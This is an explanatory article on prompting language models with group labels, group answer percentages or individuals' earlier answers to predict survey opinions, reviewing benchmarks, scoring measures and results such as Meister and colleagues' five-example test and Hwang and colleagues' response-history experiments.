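# Showing a language model a group's earlier survey answers to predict its opinions

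## The prediction task and how success is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer survey questions on behalf of people who never saw the questionnaire. This is attractive because it is faster and cheaper than surveying people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) mentions possible uses such as testing draft questionnaires, exploring subgroups and simulating people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Researchers usually test the quality of such answers by having a model predict answers that real people have already given.

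The task starts with a survey whose respondents include members of a group of interest, such as Democrats, women, adults under 30, or residents of Japan. A researcher holds back one question, the target question, and asks a model to predict either what percentage of the group chose each option or which option one particular member chose. The researcher leaves the real answers to that question out of the prompt and compares the prediction with them.

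Many of the strongest models are closed, which means users can send them prompts but cannot see or change their weights, the numbers set during training. A researcher could train an open model further on survey data, but with a closed model has to put any information about the group in the prompt. This can be the group's name or a record of how the group, or one of its members, answered other questions.

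### One question, three prompts

Take an invented target question about traffic, with adults under 30 as the group. A demographic prompt names the group and goes straight to the question:

> Answer as a group of adults under 30 would. Should drivers pay a fee to enter the city centre at busy hours? (A) Yes (B) No. Give the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

A prompt with group examples puts earlier questions first, each with the group's real percentages (invented here, like everything else in these prompts):

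> Adults under 30 answered earlier questions as follows. Should the city close more streets to cars? Yes 61%, No 39%. Should fuel taxes rise to pay for buses? Yes 48%, No 52%. Now estimate their answers to this question: Should drivers pay a fee to enter the city centre at busy hours? (A) Yes (B) No.

A response history comes from a single respondent, so it contains choices and no percentages:

> One person answered earlier questions as follows. Should the city close more streets to cars? Yes. Should fuel taxes rise to pay for buses? No. Which option will the same person choose for the next question? Should drivers pay a fee to enter the city centre at busy hours? (A) Yes (B) No.

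Published prompts vary a good deal around these patterns. For labels alone, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes nine common forms, which combine three ways of assigning the role (telling the model that it is such a person, asking it to think of one, or staging an interview) with three ways of conveying the trait (a plain description, a structured field such as "gender female", or a surname that hints at it). For group examples, the main template comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). It gives five earlier questions similar to the target, each with the group's percentages. For response histories, the main template comes from *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023). It restates a respondent's past answers as short first-person statements, for instance about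 why the person owns a gun, and then asks which option this person would select on a new question.

The invented prompts above replace the group label with survey answers, but studies usually keep the label and add the answers to it. Meister and colleagues supplied their five examples on top of the instruction to simulate the named group. Jia and colleagues gave every simulated respondent 34 background variables, such as age, income bracket and household composition, before adding anything from that person's survey history. Hwang and colleagues reported seven conditions with past answers in the prompt, of which five also included the person's demographics, ideology or both, and two used answers alone. So the gains in this literature come mostly from adding answers to a label, and these studies mostly don't show how well the answers would do without it.

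### The survey data, and what labels achieved

Three collections of survey data recur in this research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, which the Pew Research Center runs in the United States, on subjects from privacy to guns to personal relationships. Each poll has around a hundred questions and typically thousands of respondents, and the data include each respondent's answers and demographic traits. Researchers can therefore add up the answers for any of 60 groups or follow one person from question to question.

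GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to multiple countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They calculated the share of people in each country who gave each answer and compared the model with those shares, so their results apply only to groups.

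The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project that asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, is also a data source in its own right. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and received its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study, a sister project. The two projects share a core set of questions, and their joint file covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. An eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026. Newer waves matter for testing because a model's training data may include published results from older ones.

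The search for something better than a group label goes back to weak results in the OpinionQA paper. Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs towards 22 demographic groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group label as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical reply, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved towards the named group, but only modestly, and models that had matched some groups better than others before steering still did so afterwards. The scoring was also generous, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the real answers, which nobody can do when the real answers are unknown.

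Labels can also make a model overcorrect. Durmus and colleagues examined a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russian respondents called it unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable. Without a label, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that rose to 73.9%, while "acceptable" got 0.5%. The model went from underestimating the "unacceptable" share by about 30 points to overestimating it by about 43. The label made the model reproduce a stereotype of Russian conservatism instead of the real spread of Russian opinion.

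These models dated from 2023 or earlier, but results from demographic prompts have remained uneven. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings on persona prompting, the literature's usual name for the method, as mixed and partly conflicting. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the group shares produced by persona prompts differed from those in a human survey by an average of 29 percentage points. When one group favoured a position more than another in the human survey, the personas reproduced that order in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

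### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

A survey yields percentages directly, but a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and there is more than one way to get percentages from it.

The oldest method in this research uses the model's token probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends where the answer letter should come, the researcher can look up the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on, and rescale them to sum to one. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, as did Durmus and colleagues.

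The second method uses the model as a sampler. Meister and colleagues asked for a sequence of 30 letters, starting with something like ABBBAAB, in which each letter stands for one imaginary respondent's answer, and then counted the letters. With only 30 answers, the count is imprecise. If a group splits 65/35 and a model draws 30 answers from exactly that split, the tally will still be off by about 7 points on average, purely by chance. Meister and colleagues therefore published, next to the models' scores, the error that 30 draws from the true distribution would produce.

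The third is to ask the model for the percentages directly. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, uses a template that requires whole numbers from 0 to 100 that total exactly 100, in a fixed machine-readable format with no explanation. Papers call the resulting distribution "verbalized" because the model states it. This method produces no simulated respondents, but a researcher who needs them can draw them from the stated percentages with a random number generator.

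The three readings do not agree. Meister and colleagues showed this by writing a coin's bias into the prompt and asking for a flip. The probabilities on "H" and "T" were far from that bias, while written runs of flips and stated percentages were much closer to it. Stated percentages also come closer than token probabilities to real groups' answers, so part of the modest effect of labels in 2023 may be due to how the predictions were read rather than to the prompt.

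Some closed models don't offer this choice because they don't return token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the two request fields for token probabilities as "ignored". As of 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud listed the same two fields as unsupported for reasoning models. Partial access also causes problems. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an answer option can end up with no probability.

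Prompts about individuals need only a single choice as output. To get group percentages from such prompts, researchers run one for each respondent and count the choices, as Jia and colleagues did with 500 members of a Dutch panel. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods across 32 million simulated answers and found that the best output depends on the purpose. Forcing the model to pick one valid option gave the best match to individuals on most of the surveys. For the distribution within subgroups, the best method was to have the model write out a probability for every option.

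### Scoring a prediction

For group predictions the most common yardstick here is total variation distance. Take the difference between the predicted and the real share for each option, drop the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ |predicted share − real share|

Suppose a group answers a three-option question 50/30/20 and a model predicts 60/25/15. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 20. The distance is half of that, 10 points or 0.10. The sum is halved because each misplaced respondent counts twice, once as a surplus on the wrong option and once as a gap on the right one. A distance of 0.10 therefore means that a tenth of the predicted group would have to switch answers to match the real group exactly. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means that the two distributions do not overlap at all. Meister and colleagues average the distance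 over all questions and groups. They chose it over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, because that measure becomes infinite if a model gives 0% to an option that somebody picked. The percentages that models state often contain zeros.

Total variation ignores the order of the options, and many survey questions have one. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that puts everything on the neighbouring option "a fair amount" has made a smaller mistake than a model that puts everything on "not at all". Total variation scores both at 1. Their remedy is the Wasserstein distance, which numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on and measures how much share has to move, multiplied by how many steps it has to travel. They divide by the largest possible distance,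 which for N options is N − 1, and subtract from one, so that higher is better:

alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

On an invented four-option question, the real shares are 40/30/20/10. One model predicts 30/40/20/10, which moves a tenth of the group by one step. Another predicts 30/30/20/20, which moves a tenth of the group by three steps, from one end of the scale to the other. Both predictions have a total variation distance of 0.10, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing those by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.97 and 0.90.

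These scores look flattering, because even a baseline that uses no knowledge and gives each option 25% would score 0.83 on the same question. In the results by ideology and income that Santurkar and colleagues report for unsteered models, all scores lie between 0.66 and 0.83, so a few hundredths can be a real difference. A good prediction has a low total variation distance and a high alignment score. On a question with only two options, the two measures carry the same information, since alignment is one minus total variation. Ahnert and colleagues match the measure to the question, using total variation for vote choice and the Wasserstein distance for agree–disagree scales.

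For individuals, the basic score is exact-match accuracy, the share of held-back answers for which the model picked the same option as the person. What a score means depends heavily on the number of options, since blind guessing gets half of the answers right when there are two options and a quarter when there are four. Hwang and colleagues therefore also report collapsed accuracy, which merges neighbouring options such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely". The same predictions from a model given no information about the respondent scored 43% on exact-match accuracy and 62% on collapsed accuracy.

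A score of 100% is not a realistic ceiling, because people with the same traits and similar histories still disagree. To estimate what is achievable, Ahnert and colleagues train random forests, a conventional statistical method, on the same survey data. They score predictions for individuals with macro-averaged F1, a measure related to accuracy that gives each answer option equal weight, so a model cannot do well by neglecting rare answers.

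### Matching a group and predicting its members

The fee for driving into the city centre can illustrate this measure, again with invented numbers. Among adults under 30, 65% support the fee and 35% oppose it. Given only the group's label, a model predicts 80/20, reflecting a stereotype that young adults strongly oppose cars. Both options are off by 15 points, so the total variation distance is 0.15, the same as for the uniform baseline of 50/50. The researcher then adds the group examples from the earlier prompt, where 61% wanted more streets closed to cars and only 48% wanted higher fuel taxes. These answers show a less one-sided group than the label suggested, and the model changes its prediction to 70/30, which reduces the distance to 0.05.

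This is a large gain in distributional match, removing two thirds of the error, but it does not improve predictions of individual answers. The prompt is identical for every member of the group, so a model that must give one answer per person will give the more likely one, Yes, for all of them. It will be right 65% of the time whether its estimate for the group is 80/20 or 70/30.

The second invented example runs the other way. A different group of 100 people splits evenly on question A and evenly on question B, but the two answers go together:

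| | Support B | Oppose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Oppose A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If half of a group supports A, and 80% of A's supporters but only 20% of its opponents support B, then the group splits 50/50 on B. A model given only the group's identity can match that distribution perfectly, but its predictions for individuals can be no better than 50% accurate. If the prompt also includes each person's answer to A, the best rule is to predict that A's supporters support B and its opponents oppose B. This raises individual accuracy to 80%, but the predicted split is still 50/50, so the distributional match, which was already perfect, does not change.

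The difference came from joint structure, which is how answers to different questions go together within the same people. Group examples cannot convey it, because the percentages for A and B would both be 50/50 whether the two answers were tightly linked, unrelated or opposed. A response history does not show the link either, since it contains one person's answer to A and nothing about how A relates to B in the population. The model has to have learned that association in training, and if it learned none, or a wrong one, the history will not help.

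The two goals can conflict. In the group that splits 65/35, predicting Yes for everyone is the most accurate policy available without personal information, but it gives a predicted split of 100/0, a distance of 0.35 from the real one. Shuffling the real answers at random among the members reproduces the distribution exactly, but only about 55% of members then receive an answer that matches their own. Ahnert and colleagues use such a shuffle as a baseline.

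Real data show a milder version of the same split. Jia and colleagues measured both individual accuracy and the match between distributions for the same predictions, using Dutch respondents whose later answers they had held back. With background variables only, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right option 50.7% of the time on the panel's recurring questionnaires. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the most relevant answers themselves, raised this to 53.1%. It also reduced the gap between predicted and real distributions from 0.375 to 0.306 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure on which zero means identical. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a fall of almost a fifth in the divergence, next to a gain of 2.4 points in accuracy, suggests that the extra information improved the distributions more than the individual predictions. The model still got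 47% of the individual answers wrong, which the distributional result alone would not show.

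## Benchmarks that show a model a group's answer percentages

Meister and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of a group label with group examples, published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They asked five models the same questions with no group mentioned, with the group's label, and with the label plus the group's real answer percentages on five earlier questions. The models, all old by now, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, and Meta's open Llama 3 70B. It is still the study that researchers copy when they test group examples.

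### Three sets of questions

For US politics and society, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the 500 contentious OpinionQA items that Santurkar and colleagues used. They compared the predictions with the answers of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black respondents and White respondents.

For international opinion, the researchers used 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed most. Asked about drinking alcohol, for example, 95% of respondents in Pakistan called it morally unacceptable and 67% in Japan called it acceptable, while the most common answer in Britain, at 47%, was that it is not a moral issue. They kept only the 19 countries with at least 600 other answered questions, so that they had enough to draw examples from.

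Meister and colleagues created the third set to test whether the results would carry over to matters of taste, since most earlier tests had used political or moral questions. They collected 235 books that *The New York Times* had ranked among the best of the past two decades and recruited 346 people online. Each person read the title, author, genre and summary of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each one, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers then grouped the ratings by party and sex. Some differences were expected, such as Republicans' greater interest in *Redeployment*, a former Marine's stories about Iraq, and Democrats' greater interest in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*.

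Each group supplied only about 18 ratings per book, which limits how well any prediction can score. According to the benchmark's figures, 30 random draws from a book's recorded distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 18 draws would miss by about 0.15. Someone who knew exactly how all American Democrats would rate a book would therefore still score around 0.15 against the 18 or so Democrats who rated it. A prediction that gives each of the four ratings 25% scores 0.223, only about 0.07 worse.

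### Choosing the five examples

Large surveys often ask several versions of one question, so a model shown a group's answers to one version can copy them for another. To try to prevent this, Meister and colleagues converted every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the ten questions closest to the target. They kept the five of these with the most distinct answer distributions. The examples therefore share the target's topic, but copying their percentages should give a poor score.

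In one example, a practice task that the researchers wrote for human participants, the target question is whether driverless vehicles would raise or lower the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents. The examples report how much 18-to-29-year-olds had heard about driverless vehicles, how many expected less traffic in big cities (65%), and how many expected people who drive for a living to lose their jobs (78%). These answers suggest that the group knows the technology and expects it to have large effects, but none of them gives its answer about accidents.

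If the filter is meant to stop copying, "most distinct" presumably means most distinct from the target's own distribution, which a researcher can check only when the real answers are already known. Someone with a new question would use the nearest earlier questions, some of which would have similar answers. The benchmark is therefore probably harder than ordinary use, and its results may understate the gains in ordinary use.

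The prompts with examples also kept the group label, so the scores measure what examples add to a label. The label-only prompt also contained examples. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reprints prompts that follow the benchmark's structure, and the label-only version includes five questions with percentages from a random group, which the model is told to use only as a guide to the format. This is a good control because both prompts show the model how to write its answer, so any difference in scores should come from what the examples reveal about the group.

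### What five examples changed

The table gives the total variation distance (lower is better) for stated distributions. The value before the arrow uses the label alone, and the value after it uses the label plus five examples.

| Model | OpinionQA (US groups) | GlobalOpinionQA (countries) | Book ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.238 → 0.146 | 0.275 → 0.208 | 0.285 → 0.207 |
| GPT-4 | 0.181 → 0.179 | 0.319 → 0.237 | 0.248 → 0.208 |
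| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.222 → 0.200 | 0.333 → 0.252 | 0.297 → 0.221 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 → 0.211 | 0.327 → 0.234 | 0.257 → 0.208 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.292 → 0.280 | 0.397 → 0.314 | 0.239 → 0.226 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |

All five models improved on every set. On average, the distance fell from 0.232 to 0.203 on US groups, from 0.330 to 0.249 on countries, and from 0.265 to 0.214 on books. However, these averages combine three rather different situations.

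On US politics, most of the improvement came from naming the group. With no group in the prompt, GPT-4 scored a distance of 0.400 and Opus 0.452, both worse than giving every option the same share. Naming the group cut these distances to 0.181 and 0.238. Adding five examples cut Opus's distance further to 0.146, the best score in the whole benchmark, but made no measurable difference for GPT-4, which scored 0.179. GPT-4 still had room to improve, since Opus did much better with the same examples. The gains for Llama and GPT-3.5 were within the margins of error that Meister and colleagues report, and Haiku's was only just outside them, so only Opus showed a large gain from the examples on US groups.

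The country results are much more consistent. Real answers cut each of the five models' error by 21% to 28%, clearly more than the margin of error. GPT-4's error fell from 0.319 to 0.237, though it had not fallen on US groups. One plausible reason is that the models' training data contained far more about the views of Democrats and Republicans than about those of Pakistanis, so a country's name was less informative and real answers helped more. The predictions were still far from accurate. Even at the best score, 0.208, about a fifth of a country's simulated population would have to change its answer to match the real one.

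On books, adding a group label made the predictions worse. Opus's distance was 0.210 with no group in the prompt, rose to 0.285 with "Democrats" or another label, and fell to 0.207 when examples were added to the label. The label made all five models worse, and with the label alone they all did worse than the uniform baseline, which predicts 25% for each rating. With examples, they scored between 0.207 and 0.226, about the same as that baseline. The examples mainly undid the error introduced by the label, even though Opus's drop from 0.285 to 0.207 looks almost as impressive as its drop on politics. Compared with a prompt that has neither label nor examples, Opus improved by 0.003 and GPT-4 by 0.022, while GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. Haiku improved the most, by 0.044, but it started from a weak score.

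### Simulated Democrats as keen readers

Meister and colleagues traced part of the error on books to a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. When models were given only the label, 13% of the ratings they predicted for Democrats were "very unlikely to read" and 25% were "very likely", averaged over all 235 books and all five models. Among real Democrats, the figures were 33% and 12%.

The five examples shrank this gap considerably. Every question in this set has the same wording and the same four options, so any five books are enough to show that the group rarely answers "very likely". A model can use that to correct the overall level of interest it predicts without learning which books Democrats prefer. The improvement in distributional match may therefore have little to do with the group's tastes. Examples should help in the same way on other surveys that repeat one rating scale over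 many items.

Human participants who estimated the ratings from the label alone also overestimated how much Democrats wanted to read, though to a lesser degree.

### People who guessed from the same prompts

Those participants were part of a larger comparison, for which the researchers recruited 246 people to answer the OpinionQA questions and 374 to answer the books questions. They estimated the percentages from a label alone or from a label with the same examples, and each question received four estimates. The researchers left out the country questions because American crowd workers could not be expected to know opinion in 19 countries.

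The examples also helped people. When participants guessed the political answers of a group they did not belong to, such as Republicans guessing for Democrats, their average distance fell from 0.322 with the label to 0.278 with examples. When they guessed for their own group, it fell from 0.297 to 0.283. With examples, outsiders guessed as well as insiders, though the original gap between them was too small to be statistically reliable. On books, outsiders improved from 0.273 to 0.237 and insiders from 0.281 to 0.236.

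Over both sets of questions and both prompts, people scored 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The overall human figure is lower than most of the separate ones, apparently because it pools the four guesses for each question and some of their errors cancel out. Meister and colleagues consider this a poor result for the models, because people are known to misjudge the opposing party and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. That seems too harsh for the political questions, where GPT-4 with only a label scored 0.181, far better than any group of participants. The book questions narrow the gap between the averages, since neither people nor models did much better on them than the uniform baseline.

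### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

All the scores in the table come from percentages that the models wrote out. The other ways of getting a distribution from a model gave worse results and different estimates of how much the examples helped.

In Meister and colleagues' coin test, the prompt gave the correct probability of heads, so the test shows the problem without any uncertainty about opinions. GPT-4's written runs of 30 flips came much closer to that probability than its token probabilities did, but the flips were not independent. The probability of "H" changed with the position in the run, which suggests that the model was composing a sequence with roughly the right mix of heads and tails.

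On survey questions, even the written sequences fell behind. The researchers define a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" as the percentage by which the error grows when a model writes 30 sample answers instead of stating the shares:

gap = (distance of the sampled answers / distance of the stated shares) − 1

Over all three sets and both steered prompts, Opus had a distance of 0.226 when it stated the shares and 0.325 when it sampled, a gap of 44%. The gap was 35% for Llama, about 21% for GPT-4 and Haiku, and 9% for GPT-3.5. Some of this is unavoidable with only 30 answers. But GPT-3.5 had the same limit and a much smaller gap, so Opus and Llama must have had some further difficulty with sampling.

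Whether examples appear to help GPT-4 also depends on the method used to get its answers. On US groups, its stated percentages did not improve with examples, but the distance for its sampled answers fell from 0.238 to 0.204. Opus improved more when it stated percentages (by 0.092) than when it sampled answers (by 0.034). When token probabilities were used, GPT-3.5's distance on US groups rose from 0.339 to 0.519 with examples in the prompt, so a reader who looked only at token probabilities could conclude from this benchmark that group examples make predictions worse.

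Later work has confirmed the gap between stating and sampling in newer models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 separate times to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A all 200 times. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. They tried seven changes to the prompt, including demonstrations and step-by-step instructions for drawing a random number, but the average distance from the target stayed at 0.43 or more. Asking the model to state the probabilities, or to list many outcomes in one reply, reduced the distance to 0.03.

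Models from late 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness to varying degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time Jang and colleagues asked it for a random number. GPT-5.4 varied its answers much more, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of them. But it was still off by about 20 points on a fair coin. All five newer models in this test could write a list of 20 outcomes in nearly the right proportions.

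Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real American distribution. A single request for the national percentages, with no simulated people, gave a distance of 0.22. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer was identical every time for 57% of the pairs of person and question. Matching the simulated people to the real respondents did not help, but changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call lowered the distance to 0.36.

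*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that asking for a distribution matched group answers markedly better than asking for single answers. Neither this work nor that of Jang and colleagues tested group examples, but they show that the choice of output can matter more than the choice of prompt. Having GPT-4o state percentages instead of simulating individuals reduced the distance by 0.24, more than the five examples did for any model in the table.

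The problem seems to come from the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Jang and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo 2, through these stages and found that its distance from simple target distributions grew at each one, from 0.236 to 0.442 overall. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which uses the book ratings as one of its tests, also found that instruction-tuned models matched distributions worse than the versions from before that training. People who use a closed chat model don't have access to those earlier versions, so they have to work around the problem in the prompt.

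### The five-example test with newer models

In 2026 Liu and colleagues repeated the design on the same three sources with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (April 2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They needed token probabilities as well as stated percentages, which rules out many recent closed models. They also chose examples more simply. For US groups and books, they describe using the five most similar questions and don't mention a filter for different answers. For countries, they used five other questions that the same country had answered, on any subject.

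A model's stated percentages can disagree with the answer it would give. If its stated percentages for a group are 45% for A and 40% for B, the same model may well pick B when it has to choose one letter for the group. On World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability 37% of the time, averaged over the three open models.

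Liu and colleagues measured how spread out each distribution was, on a scale from 0 for a single option to 1 for equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32, so the stated percentages were somewhat too even and the token probabilities were too concentrated on one option. On the World Values Survey, the stated percentages came closer to real opinion than the token probabilities did because they matched its spread better, but they were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer.

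A low distance can come from spreading percentages evenly across the options as well as from information about the group, which is one more reason to look at the uniform baseline first. With no country in the prompt, OLMo's stated percentages were closer to Mongolia's than to those of 64 of the 65 other countries and regions in the survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread fairly evenly, so a model that gives every option a similar share scores well. Equal shares for every option would have had an alignment score of 0.863 for Mongolia, and OLMo's was 0.888.

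The paper's main measure, "net utility", is the share of questions on which a distribution's top answer agrees with the model's token probabilities, minus the total variation distance from real answers. With examples in the prompt, the net utility of GPT-4.1's stated percentages on US groups rose from 0.546 to 0.568. Its predictions may have moved closer to the group's answers, or its two kinds of output may have agreed more often, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Liu and colleagues report an average distance of 0.288 for stated percentages with the label alone, over all models and sets, but no matching figure with examples. The 0.288 is no better than the 0.276 that the five older models averaged with label-only prompts, although the mix of models and countries differs.

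For token probabilities, the distances can be worked out. These distributions agree with themselves on every question, so the first part of net utility is always 1 and the distance is 1 minus the score. The arrows again run from the label alone to the label with five examples:

| Model | OpinionQA (US groups) | GlobalOpinionQA (countries) | Book ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.474 → 0.493 | 0.453 → 0.420 | 0.581 → 0.501 |
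| GPT-4.1 | 0.553 → 0.570 | 0.476 → 0.454 | 0.699 → 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.335 → 0.429 | 0.378 → 0.388 | 0.577 → 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.368 → 0.437 | 0.402 → 0.388 | 0.533 → 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.521 → 0.551 | 0.500 → 0.468 | 0.651 → 0.620 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.497 → 0.504 | 0.534 → 0.503 | 0.592 → 0.577 |

The examples made all six models worse on US groups. They helped five of the six on countries and all six on books, although every score on books remained more than twice as bad as the uniform baseline. This pattern resembles the earlier result for stated percentages, where examples also helped least on American politics. Token probabilities already put too much on one option, so if the examples make a model more certain of the majority answer, its distance from the group's actual percentages grows even when that answer is right. The worse scores on US groups therefore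 don't show that examples mislead newer models about Democrats and Republicans.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the top answer follows the token probabilities and the spread follows the stated percentages. With the label alone, this raised agreement from 71.6% to 95.6% but also increased the distance from 0.288 to 0.338. The method therefore suits someone who wants to describe how a simulated respondent will behave, but it gives a worse estimate of a group's percentages.

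### Gains that differ between subgroups

The benchmark scores are averages over groups, so an average gain can hide a loss for some groups. Simmons and Savinov (2024), in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, looked for differences between groups. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, which asks people to rate groups such as Muslims, liberals or the Republican Party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They took the 4,397 respondents with complete answers from the 2016 and 2020 surveys, sorted them into narrow cells by age, race, gender, income, education and party, and calculated each cell's average rating of 11 groups.

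GPT-3.5 received a description of a cell and some of its average ratings and had to predict the rest. Error was the average gap in degrees between predicted and real ratings, so this experiment tests group averages and does not measure the spread of answers within a cell. Overall, the error fell as the prompt included more of the cell's ratings. It kept falling for non-Hispanic White cells, but for non-Hispanic Black cells it stayed about level until the prompt contained six ratings and then rose. Errors were generally lower for White cells than for other racial groups, and they were lower for Democrats than for Republicans.

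In another experiment, Simmons and Savinov added complete sets of ratings from up to six other cells, such as using older White men's ratings to help predict those of young Hispanic women. The average error fell again, but mainly for White cells, and errors for other racial groups barely changed. The researchers suggest this may be because they chose the examples at random. About three quarters of the respondents were White, so White cells were far more likely to get examples from other White people.

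Some of the difference could be noise. The paper reports 220 cells in one place and 570 in another, so the average cell contains between 8 and 20 people, and cells for smaller groups probably contain fewer. Averages over so few people are unreliable, and a model cannot predict their random part. Noise would explain why errors stop falling for minority cells better than why they rise. The study also used a single model, now several generations old, and its prompts presented the averages as one person's feelings. Still, the study gives a practical reason to score each group separately, particularly when the earlier survey has few members of the group the researcher wants to predict.

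## Experiments that show a model one person's earlier answers

A person's own earlier answers might help a model predict which views that person holds, which a group's percentages can't show. Hwang and colleagues ran the first clear test of this in 2023. They sampled 100 respondents from each of the 15 OpinionQA polls, which each cover a different topic. They set aside a fifth of each person's answers for the prompt, used at most 16 of them, and had the model predict the rest. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired.

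Some prompts contained all of the set-aside answers. Others contained only the three or eight closest in meaning to the target question, which the researchers found by comparing embeddings. The table shows exact-match accuracy across all topics, with a margin of error of about one point.

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 |
| 3 closest answers | 0.51 |
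| 8 closest answers | 0.52 |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 unselected answers | 0.51 |
| Demographics, ideology and 3 closest answers | 0.53 |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 closest answers | 0.54 |

A prompt with only eight of a person's own answers gave 52% accuracy, against 47% for one with only a list of traits that included age, income, religion, party and ideology. Using both gave 54%. The answers added nine points to an empty prompt and seven to a prompt that already had the traits, so most of what they contributed was information the traits lacked.

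The earlier answers in this test were unusually close to the ones the model had to predict. Both came from the same poll and covered the same topic, and Pew often asks several questions in a row with the same answer options. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to predict how important a respondent thinks safety courses are for gun owners, and the earlier answers include the respondent's reason for owning a gun. A researcher who only has an older survey on other subjects would probably see a smaller gain.

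### People who share a label and still disagree

Hwang and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of respondents with identical demographics. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The pairs typically scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so someone who knew exactly what each demographic group thinks would still predict many individual answers incorrectly.

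The paper stresses that about 80% of the pairs with similar opinions had different political ideologies, but this is only slightly below the 84% among all pairs. Ideology predicted people's political views much better than their views on guns. On guns, 45% of all pairs had similar opinions (at least 70% of their answers matched), compared with 53% of pairs with the same ideology. On political views, the figures were 16% and 38%.

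The model's accuracy fits this contrast. On political views, adding demographics and ideology to the prompt raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.51, and adding the eight closest answers raised it by only one more point. On guns, the traits also raised accuracy to 0.51, but the answers then raised it to 0.63. The answers helped most on gender and leadership, where they raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.59. On that topic, the model had predicted less accurately with the traits alone than with an empty prompt.

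Automation was the only topic on which showing the model a person's earlier answers lowered accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.48. Hwang and colleagues suggest that answers that don't fit a person's demographics can confuse the model. But this drop could easily be chance, because a margin of error of one point across 15 topics implies a margin of roughly four points for a single topic.

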